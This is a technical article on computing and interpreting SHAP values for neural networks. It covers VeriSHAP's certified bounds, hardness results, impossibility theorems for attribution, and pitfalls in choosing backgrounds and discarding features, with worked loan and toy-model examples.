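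## Provable bounds on the SHAP values of a neural network

Population SHAP requires statistics because nobody can evaluate the true regression function. But once the network, the input and the background table are fixed, a SHAP value is just a very long sum. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSHAP, an algorithm that certifies SHAP values by proving lower and upper bounds on this sum and narrowing them until they meet or time runs out.

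The algorithm comes from neural network verification, which proves statements about a network's output for a whole range of inputs, for example that no small change to an image alters its classification. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) had already used a similar approach to bound probabilities.

### Bounds through one layer

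A range of inputs usually contains infinitely many points, so a program cannot run the network on all of them. Bound propagation instead calculates limits on each layer's outputs from the limits on the previous layer's outputs.

Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Because x₁ has a positive weight and x₂ a negative one, the value is smallest when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, which gives 2×0 − 3×1 + 1 = −2. The largest value is 2×1 − 3×0 + 1 = 3. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces negative values with zero, so the neuron's output lies between 0 and 3. These limits become an input range for the next layer, and the calculation continues to the network's output.

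This version, interval bound propagation, always gives valid limits, but they are often too wide because the intervals do not record which neurons depend on the same inputs. If two neurons both equal x₁, their difference is always zero, but if each has the interval from 0 to 1, subtracting the intervals gives a range from −1 to 1. Linear bound propagation uses formulas in the inputs instead of numbers, so the two x₁ terms cancel. It is exact for linear functions but needs more memory. CROWN, a standard linear method, ran out of GPU memory on all six networks in one of the paper's comparisons, so the main experiments use a less demanding combination of the two approaches.

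### From branches of coalitions to a SHAP value

Feature i's SHAP value is a weighted average of its contributions, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), over all coalitions S of the other features. VeriSHAP sorts these coalitions into branches. Each branch fixes some features as present and some as absent, leaves the rest undecided, and contains every coalition that matches these choices. Bound propagation lets each undecided feature vary over the range between its value in the input and its value in the background, so the resulting bounds on the contribution hold for every coalition in the branch.

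The weight of a branch is the proportion of feature orders in which its present features all come before feature i and its absent features all come after. If r of the s decided features are present,

weight = r! (s − r)! / (s + 1)!

The undecided features do not enter this formula, so the program does not have to list the coalitions. It multiplies each branch's lower limit by the branch's weight and adds the results to get a lower limit for the SHAP value. It calculates the upper limit the same way. Then it splits the branches that add most to the gap between the two limits, each on one undecided feature, and repeats the calculation.

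For example, let f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1), with the input (1, 1, 1) and a single background point (0, 0, 0). For feature 1, the steps are:

1. Before any split, x₂ and x₃ can each be anywhere from 0 to 1. The output lies between 0 and 2 if feature 1 is present and between 0 and 1 if it is absent. Interval bounds therefore put the contribution between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. The only branch has weight 1, so these are also the limits for the SHAP value.
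2. Splitting on feature 2 gives two branches with weight ½ each. If feature 2 is present, the output is 1 + x₃ with feature 1 and x₃ without it, so linear bounds show that the contribution is exactly 1. If feature 2 is absent, the output is x₃ with feature 1 and 0 without it, so the contribution lies between 0 and 1. The SHAP value is now between 0.5 and 1.
3. Splitting the second branch on feature 3 gives a contribution of 1 with weight 1/6 and a contribution of 0 with weight 1/3. The SHAP value is exactly ½ + 1/6 = 2/3.

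Three branches were enough for four coalitions, which is a trivial saving, but a branch whose limits meet while 40 features are undecided removes the need to split about a trillion coalitions any further. If no branch's limits meet early, VeriSHAP keeps splitting until each branch contains a single coalition. It therefore always reaches the exact value, though this may take as much work as full enumeration.

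### When the limits meet early

In an affine model, a feature contributes the same amount to every coalition. Linear bound propagation computes this amount exactly, so the first branch already gives the exact SHAP value.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions within which the network is affine. If a branch stays inside one region whether feature i is present or absent, as the first branch in step 2 does, the contribution is constant and the branch needs no further splitting. The limits meet only when the contribution is constant in every branch. Boetius and colleagues write that the method finishes once the contribution is linear in every branch, but in the other branch in step 2 the contribution is x₃, which is linear and still ranges from 0 to 1.

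Networks with smooth activation functions, such as tanh, have no such regions. For a small network that classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous, VeriSHAP found the exact SHAP values in 25 seconds with ReLU neurons and 670 seconds with tanh neurons, but the bounds for the tanh network were within 0.1% of its output after 61 seconds.

The full algorithm saves computation by bounding the coalition values v(S) themselves and using the same branches for all features. This version no longer finishes immediately for affine models. A branch is resolved only if the output is the same for all its coalitions, and an affine model's output changes whenever a feature with a nonzero SHAP value is added to a coalition. If every feature has a nonzero SHAP value, computing exact values requires a separate branch for every coalition.

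### Runtimes on tabular data

Boetius and colleagues trained small networks on public datasets and explained ten test cases from each, with 100 background rows and up to 600 seconds per case. They compared VeriSHAP with ExactSHAP, a routine in the SHAP software that evaluates every coalition. The table gives median times in seconds. "Within 10%" means the limits on each feature's SHAP value are at most 10% of the network's output away from their midpoint. A dash means the method ran out of time or memory.

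| Dataset | Features | ExactSHAP | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, within 1% | VeriSHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| German Credit | 20 | 9 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Credit card default | 23 | – | 127 | 132 | 133 |
| Automobile | 25 | – | 81 | 213 | 316 |
| Steel plates | 27 | – | 37 | 322 | – |
| Breast cancer | 30 | – | 49 | 322 | – |
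| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 | – | – |

VeriSHAP found exact values for up to 2²⁵ coalitions, about 34 million, and limits within 10% for up to 2⁶⁰. ExactSHAP was faster wherever it worked, but it stopped at 22 features because it ran out of GPU memory. A version that processed the coalitions in batches could probably go further. For the automobile data, it would need 3.4 billion runs of a network with fewer than 2,000 weights, which is feasible on a modern GPU. The Annealing and Sonar results are therefore better evidence for VeriSHAP than the automobile result, especially the Sonar result, because its roughly 10¹⁸ coalitions are too many to enumerate.

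However, 10% of the output is a wide margin when there are 60 features. If the average output is close to zero, the mean SHAP value is about 1.7% of the output, so limits of ±10% don't determine even the sign of a typical feature's SHAP value. In a separate run on one Sonar case, VeriSHAP narrowed the margin to 1.13% in 400 seconds.

On three other datasets, VeriSHAP did not reach tight limits: hepatitis C (28 features), lung cancer (56) and online news (58). Neither the number of features nor the size of the network explains these failures. The lung cancer network had two layers of only four neurons each, while the Sonar network had two layers of 32. The width of the first limits, before any splitting, is a better predictor. Its correlation with the number of branches needed to get within 10% was 0.96 on logarithmic scales, so a user can recognize a hard case early.

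In another test, the mushroom network ranged from one hidden neuron to 32,768, and the runtime grew only in proportion to the number of weights. But most of these networks classified the mushrooms perfectly and had probably learned similar functions, so the test shows how runtime depends on the size of the network but not on the complexity of the function it has learned.

### An image in 64 blocks

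Boetius and colleagues used VeriSHAP to explain the score that a convolutional network gave to the digit 4 when shown an image of a 2 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They divided the image into an 8 × 8 grid, treated each block as one feature, and replaced absent blocks with zeros. After 25 seconds, the bounds already showed which blocks mattered. VeriSHAP found all 64 exact SHAP values in 34 seconds, although there are 2⁶⁴ coalitions, more than 10¹⁹.

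This was possible because the network's output was constant across many coalitions, and the zero baseline probably helped. Most of an MNIST image is black, and black pixels have the value zero, so replacing an all-black block with zeros changes nothing. Such a block has a SHAP value of exactly zero, and VeriSHAP never has to split on it. A photograph has few all-black blocks, and a background of real images would change many more blocks than a zero baseline does. The 34 seconds are therefore a poor guide to how long other images would take.

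### Comparison with Kernel SHAP

To see how close an estimate from sampled coalitions can get to the exact values, Boetius and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP on three datasets with larger and larger samples until the GPU ran out of memory. They repeated each run 100 times and recorded the largest error for any feature. Kernel SHAP never matched the accuracy that VeriSHAP reached. At the largest sample size, the 100 runs took the following times:

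| Dataset | 100 runs of Kernel SHAP | Exact values from VeriSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 346 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Credit card default | 123 seconds | 133 seconds |
| Automobile | 351 seconds | 316 seconds |

A single run of Kernel SHAP therefore takes one to four seconds. The paper counts 100 runs because the error can't be estimated from a single run, but an analyst could estimate the standard error from far fewer. Ten runs would take 12 to 35 seconds, much less than VeriSHAP needs on the second and third datasets, so Kernel SHAP is still the faster choice there if a small random error is acceptable.

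With exact values, researchers can also test estimators on larger problems than before. In the paper's tests, LeverageSHAP, a newer estimator, had smaller errors than Kernel SHAP. Researchers could use the same approach to check whether Kernel SHAP's confidence intervals have their stated coverage, but the paper reports only the errors of the estimates.

### Why no method is fast on every network

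Computing exact SHAP values for neural networks is #P-hard. #P is a class of problems that ask how many solutions a puzzle has, where any proposed solution can be checked quickly. One example is counting the combinations of yes-or-no values that make a logical formula true. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in #P. "Fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

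For example, suppose three parties have 3, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion needs 4 to pass. Any two parties can pass it, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3 despite the unequal votes. Shapley values are much harder to calculate when there are many parties with large numbers of votes. *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, 2008) shows that counting the orders in which a given party tips the result is as hard as any problem in #P.

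A ReLU network with only two hidden neurons can reproduce any such vote. If z is the number of votes in favour and q is the number required, the network computes

max(0, z − q + 1) − max(0, z − q),

which is 1 if the motion passes and 0 if it fails. Take an input in which every party votes yes and a single background point in which every party votes no. Each party's SHAP value is then its Shapley value in the voting game. Exact SHAP is therefore #P-hard even for a tiny network and one background point, although the hard cases need weights with many digits.

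The difficulty can also depend on which output the analyst explains. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, prove that exact SHAP is #P-hard for the predicted probability of a logistic regression, even if the features are independent. The log-odds of the same model are an affine function, whose SHAP values take one line to calculate. SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so a fast method for the probability's SHAP values would also give the average probability, which is #P-hard to compute. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) uses the same link to prove hardness for networks with one hidden layer and binary weights.

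In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) show that marginal SHAP values can be computed quickly and exactly for linear regression and regression trees. For networks with sigmoid neurons, they prove that no fast exact method exists, even with one background point, unless P = NP. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt.

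A #P-hard problem does not necessarily require exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that counts the solutions of an important class of logical formulas in less than exponential time. But Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the method does not extend to all problems with quickly checkable solutions. The algorithm also has no practical effect on SHAP. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

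These hardness results concern the worst case, so VeriSHAP may still be fast on particular networks. But unless P = NP, better engineering cannot make it fast on all of them. The networks in the tabular comparison had at most three hidden layers of 64 neurons. For much larger networks with many features, tight bounds will probably be practical only if the output is constant or nearly constant over large groups of coalitions.

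### Adding the error from the background sample

VeriSHAP's bounds apply to one network, one input and one background set, which contained 100 rows in the tabular comparison. Bounds on the SHAP value relative to the whole population would also have to include the error from sampling the background set.

Suppose the network's output is a probability and the proved limits extend 0.01 to either side of their midpoint. The Hoeffding half-width for 100 independent background points is 0.27. With at least 95% probability, the population's SHAP value therefore lies within

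0.01 + 0.27 = 0.28

of the midpoint. The two half-widths simply add up, and the confidence level stays at 95% because the proof cannot fail. Running VeriSHAP until it finds the exact value would reduce the total only from 0.28 to 0.27. Reducing the sampling part to 0.01 would take about 74,000 background points. VeriSHAP bounds the output separately for each background point, so each branch would then need about 740 times as much work.

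If the single-point values have a standard deviation of 0.1, the normal approximation reduces the sampling half-width to 0.02 and the total to 0.03, so two thirds of the total still comes from the background sample.

The combined interval is not valid when the background is a sample of the training data, which Boetius and colleagues describe as typical. The outputs of their tabular networks also have no fixed limits, unlike a probability, but bound propagation can provide limits if every feature has a known range. If the proved output limits over all possible inputs are R apart, the Hoeffding half-width with 100 points is 0.27R.

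Even VeriSHAP is unnecessary for Alice's rejected loan application, because her network used sixteen features and ExactSHAP took only four seconds on another network with sixteen features and 100 background rows. The lender could therefore remove the coalition error with little computation, but another draw of 100 background rows might still change her top three features.

The lender could settle the order of Alice's features by declaring one table of past applicants to be the intended background.

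## What an exact SHAP value says about a model's behaviour

Suppose Alice's lender declares such a table and evaluates every coalition against every row. Her SHAP values are then exact and need no confidence interval. But Alice wants to know what to change, and the exact SHAP value of her credit amount does not show whether a smaller loan would lower her risk score.

### What the values guarantee

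Alice's sixteen SHAP values add up to the network's probability that she is a bad risk, 0.94, minus its average probability over the table. A feature that never affects the network's output gets a value of zero, so a nonzero value proves that the feature affects the output for at least some mixture of Alice's data with another applicant's.

An exact nonzero SHAP value does not prove that the feature affects the prediction for Alice herself. Suppose a lender rejects only applicants who have debts and no job, and half of all applicants have a job and half have debts, independently of each other. An applicant with a job and debts gets a loan whether or not she pays off her debts. Her debts still have a SHAP value of −0.125, because they would matter if she had no job. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a feature irrelevant to a prediction can even get more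 importance than a relevant one.

A nonzero value also does not show that the feature is related to the outcome. A model may use a feature only to cancel noise in another, as when it subtracts a sensor's known drift from a temperature reading. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises SHAP for giving importance to such features. But the attribution correctly describes the model, because the model does use the drift.

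In an affine model, dividing a feature's SHAP value by the feature's deviation from its background average gives the feature's weight, which determines how the output responds to any change in that feature. In other models, the same SHAP value can be compatible with opposite responses.

### Equal SHAP values, opposite responses

Four models each take a single feature x, whose background values are spread evenly between −1 and 1. For each model, the SHAP value at x = 0.5 is the output there minus the average output over the background values.

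| Model | Output for x below 0 | Output for x of 0 or more | SHAP value at 0.5 | Change in output if x rises to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | x | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| B | 1 + 3x | 1 − x | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.5 + 2x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | −x | x | 0 | +0.1 |

Models A, B and C all have an average output of zero and output 0.5 at the input, so they have the same SHAP value. A small increase in x raises A's output, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged. Model D gives the same outputs as A for every positive x, but its SHAP value is zero because its average output is 0.5. A network with two ReLU neurons can represent any of the four models.

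*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a person wants to raise their score, which is 2 − (x − 1)². The background is standard normal, and the person has x = 1. The SHAP value of x is 2, which might encourage the person to raise x further. But the score is already at its maximum, so any change in x would lower it.

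### Why no rule for reading the values beats guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn such examples into a general theorem. It covers every attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up as the efficiency axiom requires.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution is what it would get from its own function alone.

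SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a straight path from a baseline to the input.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves within an interval around its current value. The user chooses between two candidate responses, such as rising and falling, using any rule based on the attributions.

The class of possible models must contain both responses within the interval, extended outside it by functions with two linear pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, but affine models do not. The background must also put some probability outside the interval.

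Bilodeau and colleagues judge a rule by its worst case. Its specificity is its lowest probability of a correct answer among all models with one response, and its sensitivity is the lowest among all models with the other. They prove that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin flip already achieves a total of 1, and so does a user who always answers "rising".

The proof works like the table. If a model depends on only one feature, the two properties imply that the attribution equals the output at the input minus the average output. The response within the interval fixes the output at the input, but the outputs outside the interval are unconstrained and can move the average to any value. So for every possible attribution, there is a rising model and a falling model that both receive it. A rule that answers "rising" with probability p for that attribution is right with probability p for the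 rising model and 1 − p for the falling one.

The proof of this theorem uses simple functions, although *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the theorem as one about complex functions. Only the class of models that the user cannot rule out has to be large.

Because it is a worst-case result, the theorem does not show that SHAP misleads users about most trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues also have a result about averages over models. Let f(x) = ax² − x, where a is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and explain the input x = 1 with a background whose mean is 0 and mean square is 0.6. The SHAP value is 0.4a − 1 and the slope at the input is 2a − 1. Their signs differ whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens for 30% of the models. The general result puts the figure between 25% and 50%. (This holds for backgrounds with mean zero, a condition that the printed proposition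 omits.)

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out at least one pattern of predictions for a random sample of other people that the explained prediction alone does not rule out. SHAP is never informative in this sense for decision trees of unlimited depth with continuous features. The SHAP values at an input x depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x. People in a random sample share no exact feature value with x, so a deep enough tree can give them any outputs without changing the SHAP values at x.

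SHAP becomes informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth, because a tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ different outputs. But an explanation can be informative in this minimal sense without being of much use. The negative result also holds for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more of them does not replace knowing how simple the model is.

### Testing the behaviour directly

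Bilodeau and colleagues also tested SHAP on trained networks, using five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset and explained 20 test cases for each. To find the true response to a feature, they moved its value by up to 10% of its range in both directions and recorded the outputs. They then checked whether the attributions predicted two things: whether increasing the feature raises the output more than decreasing it does, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature.

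SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all experiments. On tabular data, the plain gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better. On images, no method clearly beat guessing.

The direction test is a poor one for SHAP, however, because it treats a larger SHAP value as a sign that increasing the feature raises the output. In an affine model with a positive weight, the SHAP value is negative whenever the feature is below its average, so this rule fails even though a user who knows the average could recover the weight exactly. The sensitivity test avoids this problem because it uses only the size of the SHAP value. The SHAP values were also estimates, based on 100 background samples and 500 sampled coalitions for tabular data, so some failures may reflect sampling error.

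Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the behaviour they care about and then query the model. To see how the network would respond to a smaller loan, the lender can lower the credit amount in Alice's application and run the network again.

Checking a whole range of changes takes more runs. Suppose the feature and the output both range from 0 to 1, and the output never changes faster than the feature. If increasing the feature by some amount up to 0.05 changes the output by at least 0.01, then the output differs from its current value over at least a fifth of that 0.05 interval. Eleven runs at random points in the interval would then detect a difference with a probability above 90%, and they would never detect a difference if there were none.

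The cost rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate roughly 20,000 queries. (Their one-feature formula makes detection twice as likely per query as the calculation above, which is too optimistic if the largest change is at the end of the range.)

### Discarding a feature with zero average SHAP

Researchers often use mean absolute SHAP to decide which features matter. One study of physiological ageing used it to pick the top 20 of 48 variables. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a feature can have a SHAP value of zero for every real input and still affect the predictions.

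A small model illustrates the problem. It scores applicants on their region and on whether they own a car:

| Region | Car | Share of applicants | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | No | 25% | 1 |
| South | No | 25% | −1 |
| East | Yes | 50% | 0 |
| North | Yes | None | −3 |
| South | Yes | None | 3 |
| East | No | None | 0 |

For an applicant from the north without a car, the four coalitions have these values:

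- With neither feature fixed, the average score is 0.
- With only the region fixed, half of the borrowed values are "car", so the average is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−3) = −1.
- With only "no car" fixed, the average over regions is 0.
- With both fixed, the score is 1.

Region adds −1 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so its SHAP value is zero. The same calculation gives zero for applicants from the south and the east. Region therefore has a mean absolute SHAP of zero, and car ownership receives all the attribution. But an analyst who discarded region could no longer tell northern applicants from southern ones, although their scores are 1 and −1.

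Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their own examples with linear programming, which works because SHAP values are linear in the model's outputs. Like the region model, these examples have carefully chosen outputs for inputs that never occur. They prove that a model can depend on a feature whose average SHAP value is zero, but not that trained models often do.

The guarantee holds if the analyst also examines those other inputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature has no effect on the model's output at any combination of the features' possible values if and only if its SHAP value is zero at every such combination. The analyst can produce many of these combinations by shuffling each column of the data table separately, then compute SHAP values on the shuffled rows. In the region model, the shuffled rows include northern applicants with a car, for whom region has a SHAP value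 of −2. Region's mean absolute SHAP value rises from 0 to 0.5.

For SHAP values that are close to zero but not exactly zero, the theorem requires model outputs between 0 and 1 and draws both the inputs and the background from the shuffled distribution. If a feature's mean absolute SHAP value is at most ε, some function of the other features matches the model with a mean squared error below d²ε, where d is the number of features. With ten features and ε = 0.001, this limit is 0.1. That is a weak guarantee, because a constant can match any model with outputs between 0 and 1 with a mean squared error of at most 0.25.

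Mean squared SHAP gives a better limit. Shuffling makes the features independent, so the variance formulas for independent features apply. If no interaction involves more than q features, averaging the model over the discarded feature causes a mean squared error of at most q² times that feature's mean squared SHAP. With only pairwise interactions and a mean squared SHAP of 0.0001, the mean squared error is at most 0.0004, so the output typically changes by at most 0.02.

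These limits are averages over shuffled rows rather than real ones. If a combination of feature values makes up 10% of the real data but only 0.1% of the shuffled rows, errors on it get a hundredth of the weight they should. Discarding the feature could then badly affect people with that combination.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar limit for Kernel SHAP, with an extra term for its sampling error. The limit holds even if Kernel SHAP approximates the exact SHAP values poorly. They still do not recommend SHAP as a first choice for discarding features, because better methods exist.

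### The background as a choice of question

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) explains a prediction for an older man, first relative to the general population and then relative to other older men. Suppose a model's risk score rises by 0.02 per year of age and the man is 70. His age has a SHAP value of 0.50 relative to a general population with an average age of 45, and −0.02 relative to other older men with an average age of 71. Both values are exact, and a sampling interval around one gives no information about the other.

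A user can choose the background to suit a decision. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) suggests a reference case that matches the applicant on everything she cannot change. Those features then get zero attribution, and the whole difference in output is attributed to features she can act on. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) uses counterfactuals as the background, which for Alice would be similar applicants that the network accepts.

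Comparing Alice's prediction with the average is also a choice, and it may not match any question she has. Kumar and colleagues point out that there may be no realistic case whose output equals the average. If a model only ever outputs 0 or 1 and the average is 0.3, few people would ask why they got 1 instead of 0.3.

### Inputs that never occur

Marginal SHAP mixes the input's values with background values, whichever background is used. Kumar and colleagues object that this can force the model to extrapolate. In their example, the third feature is always the product of the first two. If someone has the values 2, 3 and 6, SHAP may keep the 2 and the 3 but replace the 6 with another person's −1. The training data contained no such case, so the model's output there may have little to do with what it learned. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*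 (2026) proves that the mixed inputs have a different distribution from the real data whenever the groups of features being mixed are statistically dependent.

Someone could exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate against real people but behave differently on the mixed inputs, so that SHAP makes them look fair. A lender could use the region model in the same way to hide its use of region. Günther and colleagues prove that when two features are always equal, changing the model's outputs for unequal values can produce any achievable SHAP values without changing any real prediction. The SHAP values therefore carry no information about those predictions.

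Janzing and colleagues' causal argument for the marginal version also answers this objection. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers a program receives. Alice's loan has a true duration, but a clerk could type any duration into the form, and the marginal value function is exactly the average output after such an intervention. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) likewise treats the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs as part of what the marginal version measures, not as an approximation error.

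This reply shows that marginal SHAP correctly describes the program. In the region model, setting the region to "north" lowers the average score by 1 in one order and raises it by 1 in the other. But a user who cares only about real applicants may have no interest in the average of these two changes.

Janzing and colleagues also fitted linear models and measured how far the marginal and conditional SHAP values were from the feature's weight times its deviation from its mean. This adds little to the argument, because that product is the formula for marginal SHAP in a linear model, so the conditional version was bound to do worse.

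Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22. Conditional SHAP avoids unrealistic inputs, but requires estimating a separate conditional distribution for each coalition. Its values can also depend on which redundant features the analyst lists. For the product model f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), with independent features that average zero, each feature gets 0.5. Listing an exact copy of x₂ as a third feature changes the values to 0.67 for x₁ and 0.17 each for x₂ and its copy, although no prediction changes. The malware paper proves that the conditional value of an unused feature can even change sign between two datasets.

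Users do not necessarily prefer realistic inputs. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts found a third version clearest, although it draws every absent feature separately and so creates an even larger number of impossible combinations.

The causal reading of marginal SHAP also applies only to the program. *FADO* (2026) notes that marginal SHAP treats the features as if none influenced another, which is generally untrue of the process that produced the data. Suppose a network's risk score falls by 0.02 when the loan is 1,000 euros smaller and by 0.03 when it is six months shorter. Changing only the amount entered lowers Alice's score by 0.02. If borrowing less also let her repay six months sooner, her score would fall by 0.05.
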